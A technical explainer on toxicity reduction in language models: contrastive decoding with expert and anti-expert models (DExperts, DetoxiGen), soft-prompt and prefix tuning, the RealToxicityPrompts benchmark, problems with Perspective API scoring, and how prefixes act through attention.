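# Soft prompt-tuning as a cheap way to build a style or toxicity expert from a shared language model

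## Language models as experts and anti-experts

Soft prompt-tuning specialises a large language model without changing its weights. It trains only a short run of artificial input vectors, which are placed in front of the text. Researchers usually apply it to useful tasks such as classification or question answering, but if the training text consists of abusive comments, the model with these vectors tends to continue a text abusively. A program can then use this abusive specialist as a negative example during generation. At each word, it compares the specialist's predictions with those of the unmodified model and makes the words that the specialist favours less likely. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind, DetoxiGen, built on OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-2. DetoxiGen descends from DExperts, which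 used complete extra models for the same job.

### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of some tens of thousands of entries. Its first operation replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a table that the model acquired in training. A text of n tokens becomes a matrix with n rows. That matrix passes through the layers of the network, and at the far end comes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

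P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

Steering methods such as DExperts change a language model's logits just before it samples the next token. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies the ratio of that token's probability to any other token's by about 2.7, while adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

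A language model's weights store what it learned in pretraining. Ordinary training calculates which small change to each weight would improve the model's prediction of the training text, then makes that change. Freezing a model means keeping its weights fixed while training something else, such as an input vector. Full fine-tuning continues training on new text with all the weights free to change, which produces a second complete model. A backbone is a pretrained model that stays frozen and can be shared across several uses. When the goal is to steer the backbone's output, the unmodified backbone is called the generator.

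### Steering with two fine-tuned models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, took GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, as their generator and fully fine-tuned two further GPT-2 models on online comments. The expert learned from non-toxic comments and the anti-expert from toxic ones. At every step all three models receive the same text so far, and each returns its own logits: z from the generator, z⁺ from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert. The program then draws the next token from

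softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

For each token, the method subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the generator's logit. Where the expert and anti-expert agree, the difference is zero and the generator's prediction is unchanged. Liu and colleagues set α, the control strength, to 2.0 for detoxification after looking at how much each value reduced fluency.

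In terms of probabilities, the same rule multiplies the generator's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and then rescales the results to sum to one. If α = 2 and the anti-expert assigns a token four times the probability that the expert does, that token's probability shrinks by a factor of sixteen before the rescaling.

A toy example in the paper uses the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his" as the next word. A list of banned words would allow both, since neither is offensive, but "her" leads towards an assault. The anti-expert captures this difference because it models how toxic text unfolds, including the harmless-looking words.

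Even when the aim is only to avoid toxicity, the expert is useful because it cancels out what it shares with the anti-expert. Both learned from comment sections, so both lean towards the vocabulary and tone found there. Subtracting one from the other removes these shared tendencies and leaves something closer to toxicity alone. Liu and colleagues were careful not to claim that the expert is free of bias. They wanted it mainly as a contrast from the same domain.

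They also tried doing without it. Put the generator in the expert's place, so that z⁺ = z, and the formula becomes

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

which at α = 2 means three times the generator's logits minus twice the anti-expert's. This version needs no non-toxic training text. It still reduced toxicity more than the earlier methods in the comparison, but with a loss of fluency and diversity, which Liu and colleagues put down to the weaker contrast between generator and anti-expert. The algebra suggests another cause. Wherever the anti-expert is nearly indifferent between tokens, subtracting its logits does little, and what is left is the generator's distribution with its logits tripled. That is a much sharper distribution, which returns to the same few favourites. The anti-expert-only form matters for the rest of the story because DetoxiGen has the same shape, applied to probabilities instead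 of logits.

A large subtraction can leave an absurd token ranked first because the anti-expert gave it an even lower probability than the generator did. To prevent this, DExperts narrows the vocabulary before applying the correction. It keeps only the generator's most likely tokens, the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 0.9 (known as nucleus sampling), so the expert and anti-expert can reorder these candidates but cannot add new ones.

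The method works only on the generator's output scores, so it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public API, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Toxicity was about the same as when they steered GPT-2.

### The usual test

Nearly all of this work relies on one benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by sampling 100,000 sentences from English web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cutting each sentence in half. The first half, about twelve tokens on average, is the prompt. The model under test generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier scores them all for toxicity. Liu and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, reasoning that the main worry is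 a user who gets abuse without asking for it, and Niu and colleagues followed them.

This gives two toxicity figures. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both describe the worst case and are easy to misread as the rate of toxic continuations. Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the small GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach that figure by writing about one toxic continuation in 38.

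A steered model could score well on toxicity by producing gibberish, so the test also measures fluency and diversity. Perplexity measures how improbable the continuations are under a larger reference model, GPT-2 XL in the DExperts experiments, and researchers read lower values as more fluent. Bland, repetitive text also gets low perplexity, so the test includes Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, which count the distinct single words, pairs and triples among the continuations and divide by the length of the text. The anti-expert-only version of DExperts produced less diverse text, with a Dist-3 of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the generator and 0.84 for the full version.

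The weak part of the test is the classifier. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that makes people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues, who built RealToxicityPrompts, had three of their own team judge samples. The three agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Gehman and colleagues also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English. They still treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, because Jigsaw calibrated the score on an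 artificial half-toxic mixture that resembles no real body of text.

Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare 960 pairs of continuations, each pairing DExperts with a rival method or with plain GPT-2. The workers picked DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. This margin is modest compared with the automatic scores, probably in part because most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless, so raters often see no difference in toxicity within a random pair.

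Another difficulty is that Jigsaw retrained Perspective over time without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts with the February 2023 version, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for one prompt, a sentence opening about an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. They also rescored the published outputs of several detoxification methods. The average maximum toxicity of one, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although its text had not changed. A newer method can therefore look better than an older one simply because it was scored with a newer version of Perspective. Niu and colleagues' comparison of DetoxiGen with older methods probably mixes two versions, because its figures for the older methods match the 2021 figures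 to the last digit.

Researchers can use Perspective itself to settle such doubts only until the service stops after December 31, 2026, a date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference. They judge that no available classifier has both proper versioning and a clear definition of what it measures.

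The same older methods turn up as baselines in most comparisons:

- Plug-and-play language models (PPLM), from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, use gradients from a small attribute classifier to push the generator's internal activations during generation, which is very slow.
- GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, runs a smaller model twice per step, once with a label for the wanted class and once with a label for the unwanted one, and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that each candidate token belongs to the wanted class.
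- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues to train the whole generator on selected text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, developed it for classification in specialist fields, and Gehman and colleagues adapted it to detoxification by selecting non-toxic web pages.

### Little data, but whole models

DExperts trains its toxicity expert and anti-expert on comments from a public Jigsaw competition on bias in toxicity classification. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it so, and as non-toxic only if none had, which gave them 159,782 toxic and 1,401,762 non-toxic comments. They left out the comments in between. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that used Perspective both to label their training data and to evaluate the results. That seems to be wrong for the expert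 and anti-expert, whose labels came from people, but it is true of the DAPT baseline, which was trained on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored lowest for toxicity. Still, the human labels are only partly independent of Perspective, because Jigsaw ran the competition and built Perspective, and its idea of toxicity likely shaped both.

To test how much data this method needs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of an expert and an anti-expert on five amounts of text, from 40,960 tokens to 10.24 million, and tested each pair on 1,000 prompts. The smallest amount corresponds to about 650 comments, under 0.4% of the toxic set, and takes around three minutes of training on one GPU. It was enough to reduce toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest of the older methods, and more data reduced it further. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an anti-expert for a local or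 unusual notion of harm that has no large labelled corpus. However, each anti-expert was used with an expert trained on an equally small non-toxic sample, so the result does not establish that 650 toxic comments would be enough for an anti-expert working alone.

The models in DExperts demand more resources than the data. When the expert and anti-expert are as large as the generator, DExperts keeps three complete models loaded, with about 2.3 billion weights in total, to steer a model of 774 million. On the full data, fine-tuning the large anti-expert took 1 hour 37 minutes on a single GPU, and the large expert took 14 hours 35 minutes. Each additional style to avoid requires another complete model to train, store and load. Smaller specialists help somewhat. Those built on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, reduced toxicity about as well, with some loss of fluency. But this only works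 if a smaller model with the same vocabulary exists, because the formula adds logits token by token, and the small specialist is still a separate model. Niu and colleagues start from this objection to separate models, pointing out that the largest language models already exceeded 100 billion weights.

A soft prompt could remove most of that burden. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes a method that freezes the language model and trains only a handful of virtual tokens, which are vectors used like word embeddings that correspond to no word. For a model with 11 billion weights, five virtual tokens contain 20,480 numbers in total. DetoxiGen makes its toxicity expert this way, combining 100 virtual tokens with the generator's own weights.

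## How virtual tokens are trained to imitate an unwanted style

A soft prompt is a matrix P with one row for each of its p virtual tokens. Each row has length e, the same as the backbone's word embeddings. Lester and colleagues stack P on top of the embeddings X of a comment with n tokens and feed the combined matrix [P; X] into the backbone, which processes all p + n rows as one text. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it. Because the virtual tokens come first, they can affect the prediction of every word in the comment.

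A written prompt influences the model in the same way as virtual tokens, but its vectors must come from the embedding table, so improving it means swapping words and checking the result. The numbers in a virtual token can take any value, which lets a program adjust them by tiny amounts in whatever direction improves the predictions.

### One training step

Suppose the training text is the comment "You people are idiots" and p is 100. The backbone reads the 100 virtual tokens and then the comment, and returns a next-token distribution at each position. The program ignores the predictions at the first 99 positions, because the next row there is another virtual token and no word in the vocabulary would be the right answer. At position 100 the next token is "You", and the loss starts there:

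L(P) = − Σ_{t=1}^{n} log p_θ(x_t | P, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the t-th token of the comment and θ is the frozen weights. If the backbone gives "idiots" a probability of 1% after "You people are", that word adds 4.6 to the loss. A soft prompt that raises the probability to 10% reduces this to 2.3. Minimising the loss over many abusive comments pushes P towards values that make abusive text more probable.

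The program then calculates how the loss would change with each number in P. The loss arises at the output end of the network and P sits at the input end, so the calculation has to work backwards through every layer, even though no weight there will change. (For this reason the training still needs a good deal of memory.) Finally an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, updates P. In outline:

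```
P ← p starting vectors of length e
for each batch of toxic comments:
    X      ← embeddings of the comments, from the frozen table
    logits ← backbone([P ; X])
    loss   ← mean of −log probability of each real token
    g      ← gradient of loss with respect to P only
    P      ← optimiser_step(P, g)
save P
```

A toxicity expert has to write abusive comments rather than grade them, so its training loss includes every token of the comment. Most prompt tuning includes much less of the text in its loss. For example, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts that make Llama and Qwen models rate a shopping chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 for toxicity, bias and personalisation. Their loss covers only the score and the marker that ends it, not the instructions or the dialogue.

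### DetoxiGen's recipe and the missing contrast

Niu and colleagues trained DetoxiGen's toxicity expert with this next-token objective. They used only the toxic comments from DExperts' Jigsaw training data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the 100 virtual tokens, was 0.1. They chose prompt tuning because it performs competitively and doesn't change the backbone's architecture, and they ran it with PEFT, an open-source library from Hugging Face.

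Training needs no non-toxic text because the loss only measures how well the model imitates toxic comments. A classifier would need examples of both kinds to learn the boundary between them. Here, labels are used only to select the comments before training starts. During generation, the unmodified backbone provides the predictions to compare against. Niu and colleagues consider the smaller data requirement an advantage for other styles too, since avoiding a style requires collecting only examples of that style.

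The cost is that toxic comments differ from a language model's usual output in more than toxicity. Write P_gen for the generator's next-token distribution, P_tox for that of toxic comments, and P_mild for that of harmless comments from the same websites. For any token,

log(P_tox / P_gen) = log(P_tox / P_mild) + log(P_mild / P_gen)

The first term on the right is what separates abusive comments from other comments. DExperts isolates something close to it by subtracting one comment-trained model from another. The second term is what separates comments in general from the backbone's broad mixture of text, which includes topic, informality and the habit of addressing another reader. DetoxiGen's expert contains both terms. (DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms, but the mixture remains.)

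Suppose commenters use "you" twice as often as people writing web pages, whether or not they are being rude. An expert trained only on toxic comments will assign a higher probability to "you", and subtracting its predictions will make the word rarer even in harmless text. Scores on the usual benchmark would barely change, because neither perplexity nor the count of distinct phrases measures topic or register.

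Niu and colleagues did not test how much of this second term their prompt picks up, but other experiments make it likely that it picks up some. Lester and colleagues trained a prompt on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature and science. The vocabulary words nearest to the trained virtual tokens often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". Janusko and colleagues tested their toxicity-rating prompts on ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements unrelated to shopping. They measured agreement with human raters by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.75 on the shopping dialogues and 0.41 on ToxiGen. The same model scored far lower on ToxiGen without the soft prompt, so the prompt had captured something about toxicity as well as something about the dialogues. Janusko and colleagues conclude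 that their experiments cannot separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that prompt tuning absorbs less of this than full fine-tuning does. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on other sources. On textbook questions, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3, but on the other five sources the two methods were within two points, and fine-tuning won on two of them. Having few trainable numbers may limit how much a prompt memorises about its training text, but the training objective still rewards learning every regularity that helps predict the next token.

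One fix is to train a second soft prompt on non-toxic comments and use it as DExperts uses its expert. This would require storing another small matrix and computing a third prediction at every generation step. Later methods build a contrast between attributes into the training loss.

### Length, starting values and model size

Training a soft prompt requires choosing the number of virtual tokens and their starting values. Lester and colleagues tested both choices on T5, a family of Google models, at five sizes up to 11 billion weights, using tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tests. They trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, kept the version that did best on held-out data, and ran every setting three times.

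In tests of prompts with 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 virtual tokens, a single token was clearly too few for most model sizes, though the 11-billion-parameter model did well with one. Increasing the length from 1 to 20 tokens brought a large gain, and going beyond 20 brought little more. Lengths above 100 appeared slightly harmful for the larger models.

For the starting values they compared:

- random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5;
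- the embeddings of words drawn from the 5,000 most common in T5's vocabulary;
- the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false", with common words filling any places left over.

Virtual tokens worked best when they started as the answer words and worst when they started as random numbers. The differences were large in the smaller models but disappeared at 11 billion weights. After training, a virtual token that started as an answer word usually still had that word among its nearest neighbours.

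The backbone's pretraining also mattered. T5 first learned to fill gaps in damaged text, and its outputs began with a special marker. Lester and colleagues had to train it for up to 100,000 more steps on ordinary continuation before prompts worked reliably. Without those steps, some mid-sized models never produced a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero. GPT-2 and the base Llama-2 models are pretrained to predict the next token, so a toxicity expert built on them avoids this problem.

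These results transfer poorly to DetoxiGen because SuperGLUE measures understanding. A SuperGLUE prompt has to make the model choose correctly among a few short answers, while a toxicity expert has to shift probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every word. A style also has no list of answers whose embeddings could serve as starting values, and the nearest equivalent would be the embeddings of insults. The results still give a reason for caution with small models. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, is far below the size at which the choice of starting values stopped mattering for T5, and Niu and colleagues do not report which starting values they used.

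### Training vectors at every layer

Prompt tuning trains virtual tokens only at the input, and each layer of the network then transforms them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) instead uses trained vectors at every layer. These replace the vectors the backbone would have computed at the prefix positions, and the words that follow attend to them directly.

Li and Liang also tested the simpler version, which trains only the input vectors and is close to what Lester and colleagues later called prompt tuning. They had GPT-2 Medium, which has about 345 million weights, write descriptions of restaurants from tables of facts. They scored the descriptions with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100. Full prefix-tuning scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning 68.2. Training only the input vectors scored 48.1 with one virtual token, 62.2 with ten and 61.9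 with twenty. Li and Liang concluded that the input layer alone is not expressive enough.

Lester and colleagues disagree, at least for large models, since their input-only prompts matched full fine-tuning in a model with 11 billion weights. Model size explains much of the conflict, because their prompts lagged behind fine-tuning in smaller versions of T5. Training settings may also explain some of it. Li and Liang tuned their learning rate around a default of 0.00005, while Lester and colleagues used 0.3, which is 6,000 times higher. A low rate can leave a soft prompt close to its initial values.

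Li and Liang's result is the closer match of the two for a toxicity expert built on GPT-2, because it also involves generating text with models from that family. However, a toxicity expert has no details to get right, unlike a restaurant description, which must give the correct price. Niu and colleagues report results only for prompt tuning, so whether a prefix would make a stronger expert is still unknown.

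In prefix-tuning, Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly made training unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. They avoided this by computing the prefix from a smaller matrix through an extra neural network, which they discarded after training. Lester and colleagues did not need the extra network. Li and Liang's longer prefixes also overfitted. Beyond about 10 positions for the restaurant task and 200 for summarising news articles, they fit the training text better but gave slightly worse test results.

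Starting values mattered most with little data. When Li and Liang trained on 50 to 500 examples, random starting values gave poor results that varied widely between runs. Starting from the backbone's internal vectors for real words gave much better results. Relevant words such as "summarization" did slightly better than irrelevant ones such as "elephant", but both beat random values. DetoxiGen used far more data, 160,000 comments, but a moderator building an expert for some local kind of harassment from a few hundred examples would be within Li and Liang's range.

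### Imitating a written prompt

A soft prompt can also be trained to imitate a written prompt instead of a corpus. For *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) assembled by hand a passage of about 900 tokens of racist, sexist and vulgar sentences. GPT-2 tends to continue such a passage in the same style. But the passage fills most of the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read at once, and the program has to process it for every text. Wingate and his colleagues therefore trained a short soft prompt to have the same effect.

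The training runs the frozen backbone twice over the same ordinary text, drawn from a large public collection called The Pile. In one run the written passage h comes first, in the other the soft prompt P. At each position the loss compares the two next-token distributions:

L(P) = E_x Σ_t KL( p_θ(· | h, x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ‖ p_θ(· | P, x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the second gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the first. DetoxiGen's loss uses only the probability of the token that a commenter wrote at each position, whereas here the soft prompt has to match the probabilities of the entire vocabulary. This method needs no abusive text beyond the one passage, but the soft prompt can at best imitate abuse as well as GPT-2 does with that passage in its context. Training one prompt took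 75,000 steps and between one and four hours on a GPU.

The compressed prompts kept the gist of a text but lost its details. Wingate and colleagues compressed a paragraph about two bakers who like to travel, then questioned the model about it. Compression hurt its answers about recurring themes less than its answers about facts mentioned once. In another test, they primed GPT-2 to be negative and had it continue "I thought the movie was". Of 100 continuations, 20 were negative with no priming, 92 with the written prompt and 94 with 32 virtual tokens. A second compressed prompt, made from sentences about cats, produced mentions of cats in 69 of 100 continuations, but in only 23 when combined with the negative prompt. This loss of detail is tolerable, and perhaps welcome, for a toxicity expert, because the general character of the passage matters more than its particular insults.

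To reduce toxicity, Wingate and colleagues paired the abusive passage with a kind one, full of sentences about kittens and second chances. The backbone predicts each token three times: with the kind passage (P⁺), with the abusive one (P⁻) and with neither (P_gen). The program then samples from

P(v) ∝ P_gen(v) · [ P⁺(v) / (P⁺(v) + P⁻(v)) ]^ω

where ω sets the strength. When a token is much likelier after the abusive passage, the bracket is close to P⁺/P⁻ and the penalty resembles the one in DExperts. But the bracket never exceeds 1, so no token gains more than a fixed advantage however kind it looks.

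Wingate and colleagues tested this on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, with GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. As ω rose, toxicity fell and fluency got worse. Nearly all the compressed prompts worked at least as well as the written passages. At a given level of fluency, the lowest toxicity often came from prompts of one, two or four virtual tokens. They say this is poorly understood and suggest that a very short prompt has room only for the essential attribute. If they are right, DetoxiGen's 100 virtual tokens may be more than a style needs, and the spare capacity could be encoding topic and register too. Niu and colleagues report no other length, so this is a guess.

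The reduction in toxicity is less impressive than the compression. At the highest ω, the written passages gave results competitive with PPLM, which Wingate and colleagues considered the best steering method of the time. But in the comparison that Niu and colleagues later reprinted, PPLM lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts only from 0.527 to 0.520.

The effect was also weaker on the larger GPT-2 models, for both written and compressed prompts. Wingate and colleagues tried every combination of generator and expert sizes, and the smallest experts reduced toxicity most in each case. This is a concern for applying soft prompts to much larger backbones. But Niu and colleagues, who trained their prompts on real comments, found that a generator usually did best with an expert built on its own backbone. The weaker effect may therefore come from how Wingate and colleagues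 made their experts, which depends entirely on how a model reacts to one odd passage, rather than from soft prompts in general.

### Stability in newer models

Research since 2024 has moved from T5 and GPT-2 to current decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it. The studies below show how much the results depend on the training settings, though none of them trained a prompt to produce an unwanted style.

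Janusko and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds. The standard deviation of agreement with human raters was at most 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B but reached 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were generally steadier, which fits the pattern in T5. The best starting values depended on the model family. Llama did better when the virtual tokens began as the words of a short instruction, and Qwen 3.5 9B did slightly better from random numbers. They also tried putting untrained random vectors in front of the text. These sometimes improved on a badly calibrated model, and when Llama 3.2 1B rated bias, a prompt trained from random values did no better than the untrained vectors. The same control would be worth running on a toxicity expert, because if subtracting the predictions made under a random prompt also lowers toxicity, some of the benefit doesn't come from training on abusive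 comments.

Other results suggest that the starting point of virtual tokens affects training speed more than final quality. *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam, 2024) trained 20 virtual tokens for Llama 3.2 1B from starting points in different regions of the embedding space, including regions far from any real word. All the starting points led to about the same quality, but training took longer from the distant ones. Many of the tokens that started far from the embeddings of real words were still far from them after training.

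Researchers still choose the virtual tokens' starting values case by case. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (2025) uses random values for Llama-3 8B and the text of a worked mathematics problem for Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, starts every virtual token as a space character so that training begins from the frozen model's normal behaviour. In DetoxiGen, this would make the expert nearly identical to the generator at first, so the correction would start near zero and anything it later contained would have come from the toxic comments. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) instead adds a loss term that favours compact, stable arrangements of the virtual tokens, and reports faster training.

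The learning rate varies far more than anything else:

| Work | Backbone | Virtual tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues | T5, up to 11 billion weights | 100 | 0.3 |
| Niu and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama-2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Wingate and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1 to 64 | 0.1 at the start |
| Janusko and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 3.5 | 32 | 0.03 |
| Sedov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | mostly 0.001 |
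| *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* | Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 13B, Mistral 7B | 100 | 0.001 |

Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients, so each number in P moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Even if every step goes in the same direction, a number needs four steps to cross the whole range from −0.5 to 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.3, and 20,000 steps at 0.00005. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of adapting Llama-3 8B and uses 0.00005 as its general rate, an ordinary value for methods that change a model's weights. A soft prompt trained at that rate on a small dataset may hardly change from its starting values, which would make prompt tuning look weaker in a comparison than it is.

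*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still lists sensitivity to the learning rate and starting values among the field's unsolved problems, although the evidence it cites dates from 2022. Niu and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs. Anyone rebuilding DetoxiGen on a small backbone would benefit from training several prompts from different seeds and comparing their loss on held-out toxic comments.

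## What a soft prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

The backbone still applies the same weights in the same order when a soft prompt precedes the text. The virtual tokens can influence later words only through attention, so the way attention combines its inputs limits what a toxicity expert can learn.

### Inside one attention head

Every layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head uses three weight matrices to turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares that position's query q_i with the key k_j of every position up to and including i:

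s_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The head's output is an average of the values v_j, weighted by these scores:

t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij = s_ij / Σ_r s_ir

The weight A_ij is the attention from position i to position j. Now place p prefix positions in front, with scores s′_im and values v′_m. The words of the text keep their scores, but the denominator grows. Write a_i for the share of attention that goes to the prefix:

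a_i = Σ_m s′_im / (Σ_m s′_im + Σ_j s_ij)

t′_i = (1 − a_i) t_i + a_i b_i

where b_i is the average of the prefix's values, weighted by the scores s′_im. The new output is a mix of the original output and the prefix's values. Both a_i and b_i depend on the query, so different words can receive different mixes.

Within a layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the words of the text. This limit is central to the argument of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023). Suppose a word's attention weights on three earlier words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without a prefix, and adding one takes half of the word's attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first is still twice the second. Full fine-tuning can change these ratios because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

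A prefix of p vectors could in principle push the output in up to p independent directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, which makes b_i almost constant. They suspect that this is because each prefix vector has to attract attention through its key and also set the direction of the push through its value, and the two requirements conflict. This may not be much of a loss for a toxicity expert, since a roughly constant push towards abuse is close to what it needs.

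The same formula covers prompt tuning. Virtual tokens come first and attention only reaches backwards, so the vectors at their positions don't depend on the comment that follows. Prefix-tuning sets those vectors freely in every layer, so some prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, but not the other way round. DetoxiGen's 100 virtual tokens therefore can't do anything that a prefix can't. Li and Liang also tried placing the trained vectors between the input and the output, where they can't affect how the model processes the input, and this did worse than a prefix.

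### Long texts dilute a short prompt

The share a_i depends on how much text competes with the prefix. If the prefix positions have an average score r and the n words of the text an average score c, then

a = p·r / (p·r + n·c)

With 100 virtual tokens and equal average scores, the prompt gets 76% of the attention when the text has 32 tokens, 9% when it has 1,000 and 1% when it has 10,000. Training shapes the keys, so it can raise r. To keep the same share in a text ten times as long, r must be ten times as high relative to c, which means adding about 2.3 to q · k / √d for every prefix position. But the virtual tokens stay fixed after training, which uses comments of whatever length the corpus contains.

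Real attention heads don't give equal scores, so these percentages only illustrate the trend. They are still a reason for caution about the usual benchmark, where a prompt and its continuation total about 32 tokens at most, so DetoxiGen's soft prompt is about three times as long as the text it has to influence. In a long chat, the toxicity expert would also read many pages of steered text, which should be mostly polite and may pull its predictions back towards the generator's. The difference between the two would then shrink, and so would the correction. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it on DetoxiGen.

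Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame this trade-off for the poor record of prefix-tuning on recent models. A short prefix fades in a long text, while a long prefix crowds out the text itself. They compared a prefix of 32 vectors per layer with LoRA, which trains small matrices whose product it adds to the frozen weights. On Llama-2 7B Chat, accuracy was:

| Task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
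|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (28 classes) | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% |
| Sorting encyclopedia abstracts into 14 topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| Questions about dates (6 options) | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% |

These gaps are large, but the set-up put prefixes at a disadvantage. Each training set had one example per class, for a total of 6 to 28 examples. The learning rate was 0.00002, which may have been too low to move some prefixes far from their starting values. The results are good evidence that a prefix is hard to train with settings that suit LoRA, but weaker evidence that dilution is the cause.

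Their remedy moves the prefix's contribution outside the attention average, so a longer text does not shrink it. It adds a term, φ(q_i)ᵀM, to the head's output, where φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. The method reached 45.2%, 92.7% and 71.2% on the three tasks. No one appears to have built a toxicity expert this way.

Theory about written prompts finds a similar trade-off, with the same two ways to fail. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that a prompt much shorter than the task usually cannot make a model succeed if it fails without the prompt. They also prove that if the prompt is much longer than the task, then with high probability the model gives the same answer to all queries that have the same length and the same last token. Their proofs concern prompts made of real words, so the results don't necessarily hold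 for soft prompts.

### Whether a prefix can redirect attention

Petrov and colleagues tested their argument on small transformers that they trained from scratch. One model, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix of one vector for the same task gave 0%. The attention weights showed that the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, while descending order requires attending to the largest first. A prefix can draw attention away from all the digits, but it cannot reverse which ones get more attention than others.

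Another model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it performed each about equally often. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The model already had attention heads for every task, and the constant bias added by the prefix was enough to select one.

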